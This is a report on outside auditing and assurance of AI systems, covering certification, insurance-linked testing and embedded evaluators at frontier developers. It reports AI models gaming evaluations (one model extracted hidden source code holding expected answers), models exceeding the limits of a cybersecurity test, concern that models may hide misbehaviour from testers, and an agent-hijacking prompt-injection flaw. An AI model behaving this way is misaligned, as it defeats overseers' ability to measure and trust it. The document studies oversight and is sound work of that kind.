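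Several rules protect the auditor's independence. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, carry out its internal audits or subcontract the certification audit. The people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. The certifier must also calculate the audit time by a set method and may not reduce the total, which guards against the underpaid audits seen in Gujarat. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the rules don't provide for random assignment or routine repeat audits by someone else.

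The rules also require the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit properly without it, the audit cannot go ahead. However, the certifier makes that decision itself, and it has a financial incentive to proceed because it earns nothing if the audit does not happen.

Accreditation of these certifiers is recent. DQS (2026) received its American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026. BSI (2026) announced its own American accreditation in March and said it was the first certifier to be accredited by three national bodies, the other two being the Dutch accreditor and Britain's UKAS. UKAS, which had been developing this accreditation, has therefore begun to grant it.

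Certified companies sometimes claim more than their audits can support. In the press release *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group claimed that its certificate lets business customers "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services. A customer that skipped its own review would be judging Aventra's software by an audit of the company's management, and the certifier may never have tested the software itself.

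### How many companies have one

ISO's yearly survey covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. The survey counts certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from certifiers with recognised accreditation, so it is more reliable than the numbers in marketing material. In August 2026 NovelVista put the total at roughly 350 organisations and wrote that no official count existed, but the survey has since provided one. Aventra's press release in October gave "fewer than 400". Neither company named its source.

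If those estimates are about right, ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, has about 250 certificates for every one on AI management. GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) gives a total of 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. The comparison is a little unfair because the information-security standard has existed since 2005.

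Even a large number of certificates would not show that certification makes AI safer. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* attributes demand largely to new regulation and to the rules that big customers such as Microsoft set for their suppliers. Jose Bishop, who runs a certification company, complained to IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification as something they need "to remain commercially competitive" and not as a real help in managing risk. Bishop was advertising a supposedly better service, but this is still a striking concession from a certifier.

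A study of whether certification is effective would compare serious AI failures at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies, before and after certification. It would need the data from before certification because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Such a study would be difficult today because there are only a few hundred certificates and no reliable public count of AI failures.

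### Tying tests to insurance

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, created the standard and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. The standard covers areas including security, safety and reliability. An outside audit firm checks the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it should not. The certificate lasts a year, and the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months.

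This is closer to what the CV firm's customers want to know, because somebody tests the product. The insurance also gives the insurer a financial reason to want proper testing. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a £2 million insured loss, but lenient testers put the chance at 1%. An insurer relying on their estimate expects to pay out £20,000 a year on average and charges £25,000 for the cover, but its payouts actually average £60,000. It loses £35,000 a year on average even if nobody discovers that the testers were lenient, whereas a lenient auditor in the earlier inequality loses money only if the leniency is exposed.

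That incentive depends on who bears the loss. If AIUC earns a fee on each policy while another insurer pays the claims, AIUC gains from selling more policies, at least until the other insurer objects. AIUC also writes the standard its customers must meet, so it benefits if the standard looks demanding but enough companies can pass it.

Insurance covers only harm that leads to a claim. If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client will probably notice and demand compensation. Job applicants seldom learn that a system ranked them wrongly, so the insurer has less reason to worry about such errors.

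Insurance claims could eventually show whether the tests predict failures. Most other AI schemes provide no way to check this. But a first year without claims would be weak evidence about the tests. If 100 insured agents each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a claim, there is a 37% chance of no claims in the first year. If the true risk is twice as high, the chance is still 13%.

### Singapore's pilot

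Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to promote AI testing, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025. They paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested real applications, such as chatbots and document summarisers, in the settings where people used them. The pilot issued no certificates and set no common pass mark.

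The participants found it hard to decide what to test, because they could learn little about a particular application from general benchmarks. They rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Checking only the final answers was sometimes not enough, so testers also examined intermediate steps, such as which documents a chatbot had retrieved before it answered. Because people could not read all the answers, many participants used a second language model to grade them, and learned that they had to check its grades against human judgement.

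A calculation shows why that check matters. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and the grading model grades 90% of both right and wrong answers correctly. In 1,000 answers, it will catch 18 of the 20 errors but also reject 98 good answers. The tester would report a failure rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. If people recheck the 116 rejected answers, they can remove the false alarms, but they will still miss the two errors the model accepted.

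The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test deployed AI products within a few months when the owner cooperates. But the owners had volunteered, so the pilot is much weaker evidence about what happens when a company fears the result. It also ended too soon to compare the testers' findings with later failures.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is checked | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | An AI application in use |
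| Technical tests by outsiders | Not required | At least every three months | The main activity |
| Result | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | One-year certificate | Findings, no certificate |
| Who gains if it succeeds | Certifiers, consultants, course providers | AIUC, its insurers and auditors | Testing firms; Singapore's AI industry |

### A prototype tested on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment method intended to be complete and usable by any trained assessor. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a scoring grid to rate each stage of the project, from the original idea to monitoring after release, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The way people worked and the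 results they got are rated separately.

The whole system receives one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This seems good because it separates a lack of evidence from evidence of a fault. In the EU's platform audits, by contrast, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it could not establish the facts.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems: a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned, and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each, so the interviews took 11 to 22 hours in total before any analysis. They did not interview any of the people seeking housing.

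The interviews revealed that leaders had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to be seen using AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, a user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. In both projects staff had left and taken knowledge with them, so Kim and colleagues recommend a first assessment before anyone builds the system.

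These findings are useful, but they concern how people ran the projects. The team did not collect data on the systems' results, such as the models' accuracy, so half of the scoring grid remains largely untested. The researchers also applied their own method and revised it after the first trial. Having two separate teams assess the same system and comparing their grades would be a stronger test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is exploratory and that proving effectiveness would take a long study with a comparison group.

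Six outside experts also reviewed the method. Most found it clear and thorough, though one thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom" any organisation the lawyer had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies currently lack incentives to take part. (A research centre sponsored partly by PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the work.)

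Their definition of a third party is also looser than ISO/IEC's. It includes anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. Under the ISO/IEC definition, that colleague's check would be first-party.

### What reviews of published audits leave out

Reviews of the research literature are broader but cover a different activity. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Outside auditors with no contract often struggled to get information, and companies could retaliate against them. The review is now mainly of historical interest, because its academic sample ends before New York began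 enforcing its hiring law and the EU's platform audits started.

The newer review by Davis and colleagues began with 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates, and kept 58. The researchers wanted only audits that look beyond the model to the surrounding system, so the proportion kept does not measure the quality of AI audits.

Of the 58 documents, 65.5% only proposed an approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, often because outsiders could not get the data or model. The documents contained more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, so the field has not settled on common criteria, at least in its published research.

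The search ended in November 2024, too early to include ISO/IEC 42006, AIUC-1 or Singapore's pilot. Davis and colleagues also excluded ISO standards and could not access confidential commercial audits. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that researchers design more of these audits than they carry out, but not of how many audits companies buy.

Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the firms that audit online platforms under EU law. Most lawyers and accountants would call those firms external. The share of "internal" audits therefore can't be compared across reviews without checking how each one defines the term.

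### How many auditors there are

In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early survey of the profession. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithm audits, received survey answers from 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. According to Kim and colleagues, the survey found that standards for evaluating AI systems were minimal at best. Such a survey can show what auditors think they lack, but not how many competent auditors exist, because people chose whether to answer and nobody tested their skills.

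A 2024 British government market study counted 524 companies selling AI assurance but classed only 84 of them as specialists. The others included large consultancies and technology firms that also sell other things. The study estimated that the 524 companies employed about 12,600 people in AI assurance. This work includes providing software tools and advice, so the number of people who could lead an independent audit must be much smaller.

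The rules for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 could prolong the skills shortage described in the government's 2025 roadmap. To lead an audit team, a person must have taken part in at least three audits against that standard, although three information-security audits count instead until the end of 2027. If 400 companies have had a first audit, and each audit had room for one trainee leader, those audits could have trained at most 133 leaders. Surveillance audits would add some more.

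If each managed 15 audits a year, 133 audit leaders could carry out about 2,000. That would be plenty for the present market, but far too few if a law suddenly required certificates from tens of thousands of companies. Certifiers could recruit from the much larger group of information-security auditors, but each recruit would need at least a year's experience related to AI and would still be better qualified to examine procedures than models.

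Good figures on fees would help to show whether a shortage of auditors is developing, since fees normally rise when auditors are scarce. Certifiers have to tell their clients what an audit costs, but ISO/IEC's rules do not require them to publish their fees. The figures would also need to include the hours worked and the tests performed, because a low fee may reflect efficient auditors or a superficial check.

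The number of certifiers is even weaker evidence of how many people can test the most capable models. An auditor can calculate selection rates for a New York employer, or review a company's AI policies, without being able to find a hidden fault in a language model. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors will need to choose from a much smaller group.

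## Outside assessment of the leading AI developers

Few outside organisations can test the most capable AI models or judge how well their developers manage the risks. The most active are the British and American governments' AI institutes and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Most early assessments tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR has since moved on to reviewing developers' own risk reports, and in October 2026 six of its staff began working inside Anthropic.

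### Tests before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final release candidates.

The institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf, led OpenAI to fix weaknesses. The British team began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before the agent's release, and later tested those of GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the team had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the software that monitors for dangerous requests. The team sent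 OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained its filters in response to some of them. The American team found two security flaws in the agent. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions that hijack the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Security flaws suit this kind of test, because the tester can demonstrate the attack and the developer can check that the repair works. A model's capabilities are much harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, the model's full written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it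 can complete half the time.

The model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
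| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, based partly on OpenAI's own scores from other tests and on the general trend in AI.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misbehaviour inside the company. A future model that misbehaved less might worry METR more, because it could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that testing a model shortly before release cannot establish which is the case, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research, which specialises in AI models that deceive their developers, makes a related argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary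 for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that tests of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, since it wants to do the deeper work itself, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol supports its argument.

Outside testing also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had reported incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Some of these tests deliberately use weakened safeguards. Developers therefore have a reason besides secrecy to be careful about who receives their least restricted models.

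### Reviews of the developer's own evidence

An outside reviewer can also examine the developer's tests and arguments instead of testing the model. OpenAI arranged such a review before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download this model's weights and retrain it, so OpenAI had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company concluded that even this copy did not reach its "High" risk threshold.

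METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received a draft of OpenAI's paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. According to OpenAI's published description of the model, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures and updated an old virology test. The review improved the evidence with little effort, but the reviewers did not repeat the experiments, so they had little chance of noticing a result that OpenAI had reported wrongly.

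METR went further in reviewing Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, from summer 2025. Anthropic argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against people. METR (2025) read drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to leave out of the public version, then obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk and thought the redactions were justified on balance. Both organisations revised their documents several times during the review.

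A later review was less favourable. METR (2026) judged that the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had provided five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

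Access to the private text was useful again for the next report, in August. The public version stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but readers learned how close the estimate was to two only because an outsider had seen both versions.

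METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes two such three-week exercises in 2026. One METR employee worked on Anthropic's systems, and another worked with a colleague from Redwood Research on OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. These results may be more informative than METR's agreement with a written argument, because a monitor either misses an attack or catches it.

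### The four AI Assurance Levels

These exercises differ so much that a reader learns very little from the label "independently assessed". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by what the auditor can see, how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company the audit covers. Staff of METR, Apollo and other assessors co-wrote the paper, so some of the people who would do these audits helped to design the scale.

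At level 1, the auditor examines one AI system. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning, switch off safety filters and see a limited set of internal documents. It accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Such an audit can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents. It would not detect a second, riskier model that the company did not mention.

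At level 2, the auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices. It has partial access to the models' internals, samples of training records and data on past incidents, and it interviews staff in several departments. It bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model it examined is the one customers use. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it, so it can expose carelessness and selective reporting but probably not fraud.

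A level 3 audit covers the entire company over several years. The auditor can inspect every model's weights and the training data, question anyone relevant, and monitor major training runs as they happen. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the auditor's unredacted reports. The auditor relies very little on the company's word, but it assumes that the monitoring equipment works.

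Level 4 is designed for the case where a well-funded company is trying to cheat, so several independent teams check the computing hardware itself and inspect buildings at short notice. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and think governments would probably need to take part.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Expected to be ready (as of January 2026) |
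|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest level reached in current practice, and METR's review of the first sabotage report one of the earliest examples of it. They thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was infeasible.

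Outside assessments have since gone beyond level 1 in some respects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR examined the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies, a much broader subject than one product. But the assessment window was only four weeks, and level 2 requires months. METR's current work inside Anthropic comes closer to level 2, though it has not yet lasted long enough either.

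The forecast for level 2 was therefore slightly optimistic, and the judgement about levels 3 and 4 still holds. No assessor has a multi-year right to examine whatever it likes at a leading developer, and no oversight body inspects the assessors' work. Each level also combines requirements that an assessor may meet only in part. METR already meets the level 3 rule on payment because it takes no money from the companies, but its access falls well short of level 3.

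Some technical groundwork has begun. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute run by Miles Brundage, with Google DeepMind. The pilot let an evaluator test a model without showing Google the questions. This would help prevent a company from tailoring a model to pass a particular test, as happened with certified health-records software. The developer also would not have to hand over the model.

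### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise on 12 September, but the two companies have carried it out quite differently. Amodei also wants legislation on the subject.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy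 Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task:

| Assessor and host | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, including those from AI that speeds up AI research | Its conclusions, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
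| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | Its findings, after redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | A report on released models only, after redactions |
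| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning, listed in METR's row, is training that rewards a model for successful results. It makes sense to examine this training because a model may learn to cheat during it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated on METR's tasks.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms of the assessment. The non-profit's staff have access for six weeks from early December to a handful of models, records of earlier tests and documents from OpenAI's case that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will report publicly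 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce also says that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. This conclusion seems correct based on the published terms, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

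Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's safety committee will see those results. This is the most serious restriction on Transluce because internal models are often more capable than released ones, and much of the reason for putting assessors inside companies is to examine what happens before release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. If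 OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks that turn out to be wrong, but auditors often learn from interviews that the written records are incomplete.

Payment creates less of a conflict of interest here than in most auditing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, looks less like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined,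 but a firm has more than a fee at stake when its client might buy it.

### The first embedded report

The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced full reports. METR published its first major result at Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

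METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly in a report about what makes AI research faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

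Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where the evidence is ambiguous. Investors also rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the auditor's files, but the PCAOB inspects some of those files, and nobody does the same for METR. With Anthropic's consent, another assessor with the same access could read the redacted evidence and report whether it agreed with METR's conclusion. This would not reveal anything to competitors.

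### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic describes one of the commitments as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In early December, the White House gave six signatories until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

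The pledge is easy to keep because companies can choose "evaluators" over "auditors", and an evaluation may measure only what one model does. OpenAI says its four pilots fulfill its commitment under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Yet none of the four assessors is assigned to check OpenAI as a whole against a standard. If those pilots are enough, another company could probably meet the deadline by contracting for a short study of one model.

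The pledges also don't name a standard that auditors must meet. This is a fair criticism, although firms that sell AI audits would gain business if the pledges named a standard they already follow. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has published a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. The White House could have asked the companies to require a similar standard.

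A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty under the accord. It might be embarrassed, or annoy a government that buys its products, but neither would necessarily lead it to choose a demanding auditor over an easy one.

According to MINT Research, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Developers will have had almost 18 months' notice, compared with the roughly four weeks the White House gave the companies when it announced the December date. Some of the best-known assessors are already busy.

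Those assessors may be limited more by a shortage of qualified people than by money. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs roughly $1 million, so that sum would cover about 70 audits if METR spent it on nothing else. But if each of the six companies needed a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, assessors would need 36 people who understand frontier models well enough to question their developers and who do not already work for one.

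### Whether the assessors can be independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small, and says that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

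METR's lack of authority is the hardest of these points to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot remove them. METR can publish its opinion, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

METR's refusal of payment only partly protects its independence. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier developers could stay below such a limit with so few possible clients. METR says donations fund it, so it avoids this problem. However, the earlier inequality about lenient auditors can also apply to an assessor that stands to lose access rather than a fee. Without access, METR could not do much of the work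 its donors pay for, so it still has a reason not to offend the companies.

The assessors do not claim to be regulators. METR wrote that readers should not treat its GPT-5.6 Sol test as "robust formal oversight", and that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on unpublished information. OpenAI's review had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR thinks it is worth working out how outside assessment should function before adding the complications of formal oversight. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove.

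Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo adds that an assessor must be free to tell the public about the limits of its work. Under that rule, a company can still withhold evidence but cannot hide that it did so.

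METR's record offers some evidence that an assessor can criticise a developer without losing access. METR found fault with Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, and Anthropic expanded METR's access in October. METR then criticised the wording of the August report while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. But both disputes were about how well a report supported or described its conclusions. No outside assessor has yet publicly told a leading developer that a nearly finished, commercially important model is too dangerous to release, which is when a company would be most tempted to replace its assessor.

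Using several assessors reduces dependence on any one of them. Apollo, METR and Transluce will each examine different material at OpenAI, looking for signs of misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. If two of them examined the same training run without seeing each other's results, any disagreements would give some idea of how reliable each one was. Hugging Face is in talks with Anthropic about a role as an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

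Randomly assigning assessors, as in Gujarat, would achieve little at the leading developers because only a handful of assessors are qualified. A government institute could still choose parts of an assessor's work for a second team to repeat, which would require only a few extra people. The developers would have to agree in advance to give that team access, and none of the published agreements includes such a promise.

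## Rapid technical change and the case for waiting

An AI developer may replace a model before an auditor has finished examining it. Some people conclude that certification should wait until the technology stabilizes, while others think the speed of change makes outside checks more urgent. Release dates and test scores give a rough idea of how fast AI products change, and we can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much this matters for audits.

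### How fast models, tests and standards change

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship models from seven large developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The average gap between one release and the next, from any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

An auditor who works with one developer cares about that developer's own releases, which are further apart than those of all the companies combined. The companies made 24 releases in 2025, an average of one per company about every three and a half months, and 23 in the first half of 2026, or one per company every 55 days. OpenAI's main models fit this pattern. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (84 days later) and GPT-5.5 on 23 April (49 days later).

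Counting releases can exaggerate the pace, because some new models are only slightly better than the last. Tunguz, an investor who analysed models released since November 2025, found no upward trend in the number of releases and a gap of about 3.5 months between large improvements in the best model. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. If releases become more frequent while capability rises steadily, the average release brings a smaller change, so an auditor loses less by skipping some. However, Segreto's and Tunguz's figures end by the middle of 2026, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced extremely fast since about the summer of that year.

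Rapid progress also makes tests obsolete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions meant to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to challenge models for years were becoming too easy within months. Once every good model scores near the top, a test can't distinguish between them. This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on low scores to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It matters much less for the CV-screening tool, because the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates remains a useful measure when the tool gets better at ranking.

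Official standards change far more slowly. The European Commission asked for standards under the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one appeared in the Official Journal 41 months later. From January 2024 to June 2026, the companies in Segreto's count released 59 flagship models. The first standard covers quality management, so a new model does not make it out of date, but a standard that prescribed particular tests for dangerous abilities could be obsolete before it was published.

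### The arithmetic of audit lag

Suppose an auditor starts work on the day a version is released and needs L months, and the developer releases a new version every V months. The current version has no finished audit for its first L months, and has one for the remaining V − L. The share of the time when customers can consult a finished audit of the current version is therefore

(V − L) / V

If L is as long as V or longer, the share is zero.

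| Audit takes (L) | New version every (V) | Share of time with a finished audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 14% |
| 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 1 month | 2 months | 50% |

In the third row, each audit is ready a month after the developer has replaced the audited version, so the developer could pay for audits continuously and never have one for its current product.

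The formula slightly understates how useful audits are, because auditors can start before release, as METR and the government institutes do. If the auditor in the third row got each version six weeks early, the share would rise from zero to 25%, although the audits would overlap and need two teams. Customers also keep using older versions. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT only in June 2026, so a three-month audit would have been useful for 13 of those 16 months to the few subscribers who still had access. An audit of one version also gives some information about the next if little has changed.

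Waiting would improve these shares only if audits sped up more than releases did. The average gap between one company's releases roughly halved from 2025 to the first half of 2026, so an audit that took three months in 2025 would have had to take about a month and a half in 2026 to keep the same share. The gap may keep shrinking, so waiting until the technology settles down could mean waiting indefinitely. The case for waiting is more convincing when it rests on what people will learn in the meantime.

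### What a government could gain by waiting

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the direction of a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

This dilemma applies to certification schemes as well as to AI. A government that writes a standard early has to guess which faults matter. If it guesses wrong, companies will have paid to comply and auditors will have trained in the wrong methods, so both will have reasons to oppose changing the standard. Car regulators, for example, relied on predictable laboratory tests for emissions until the Volkswagen scandal pushed them to add other tests.

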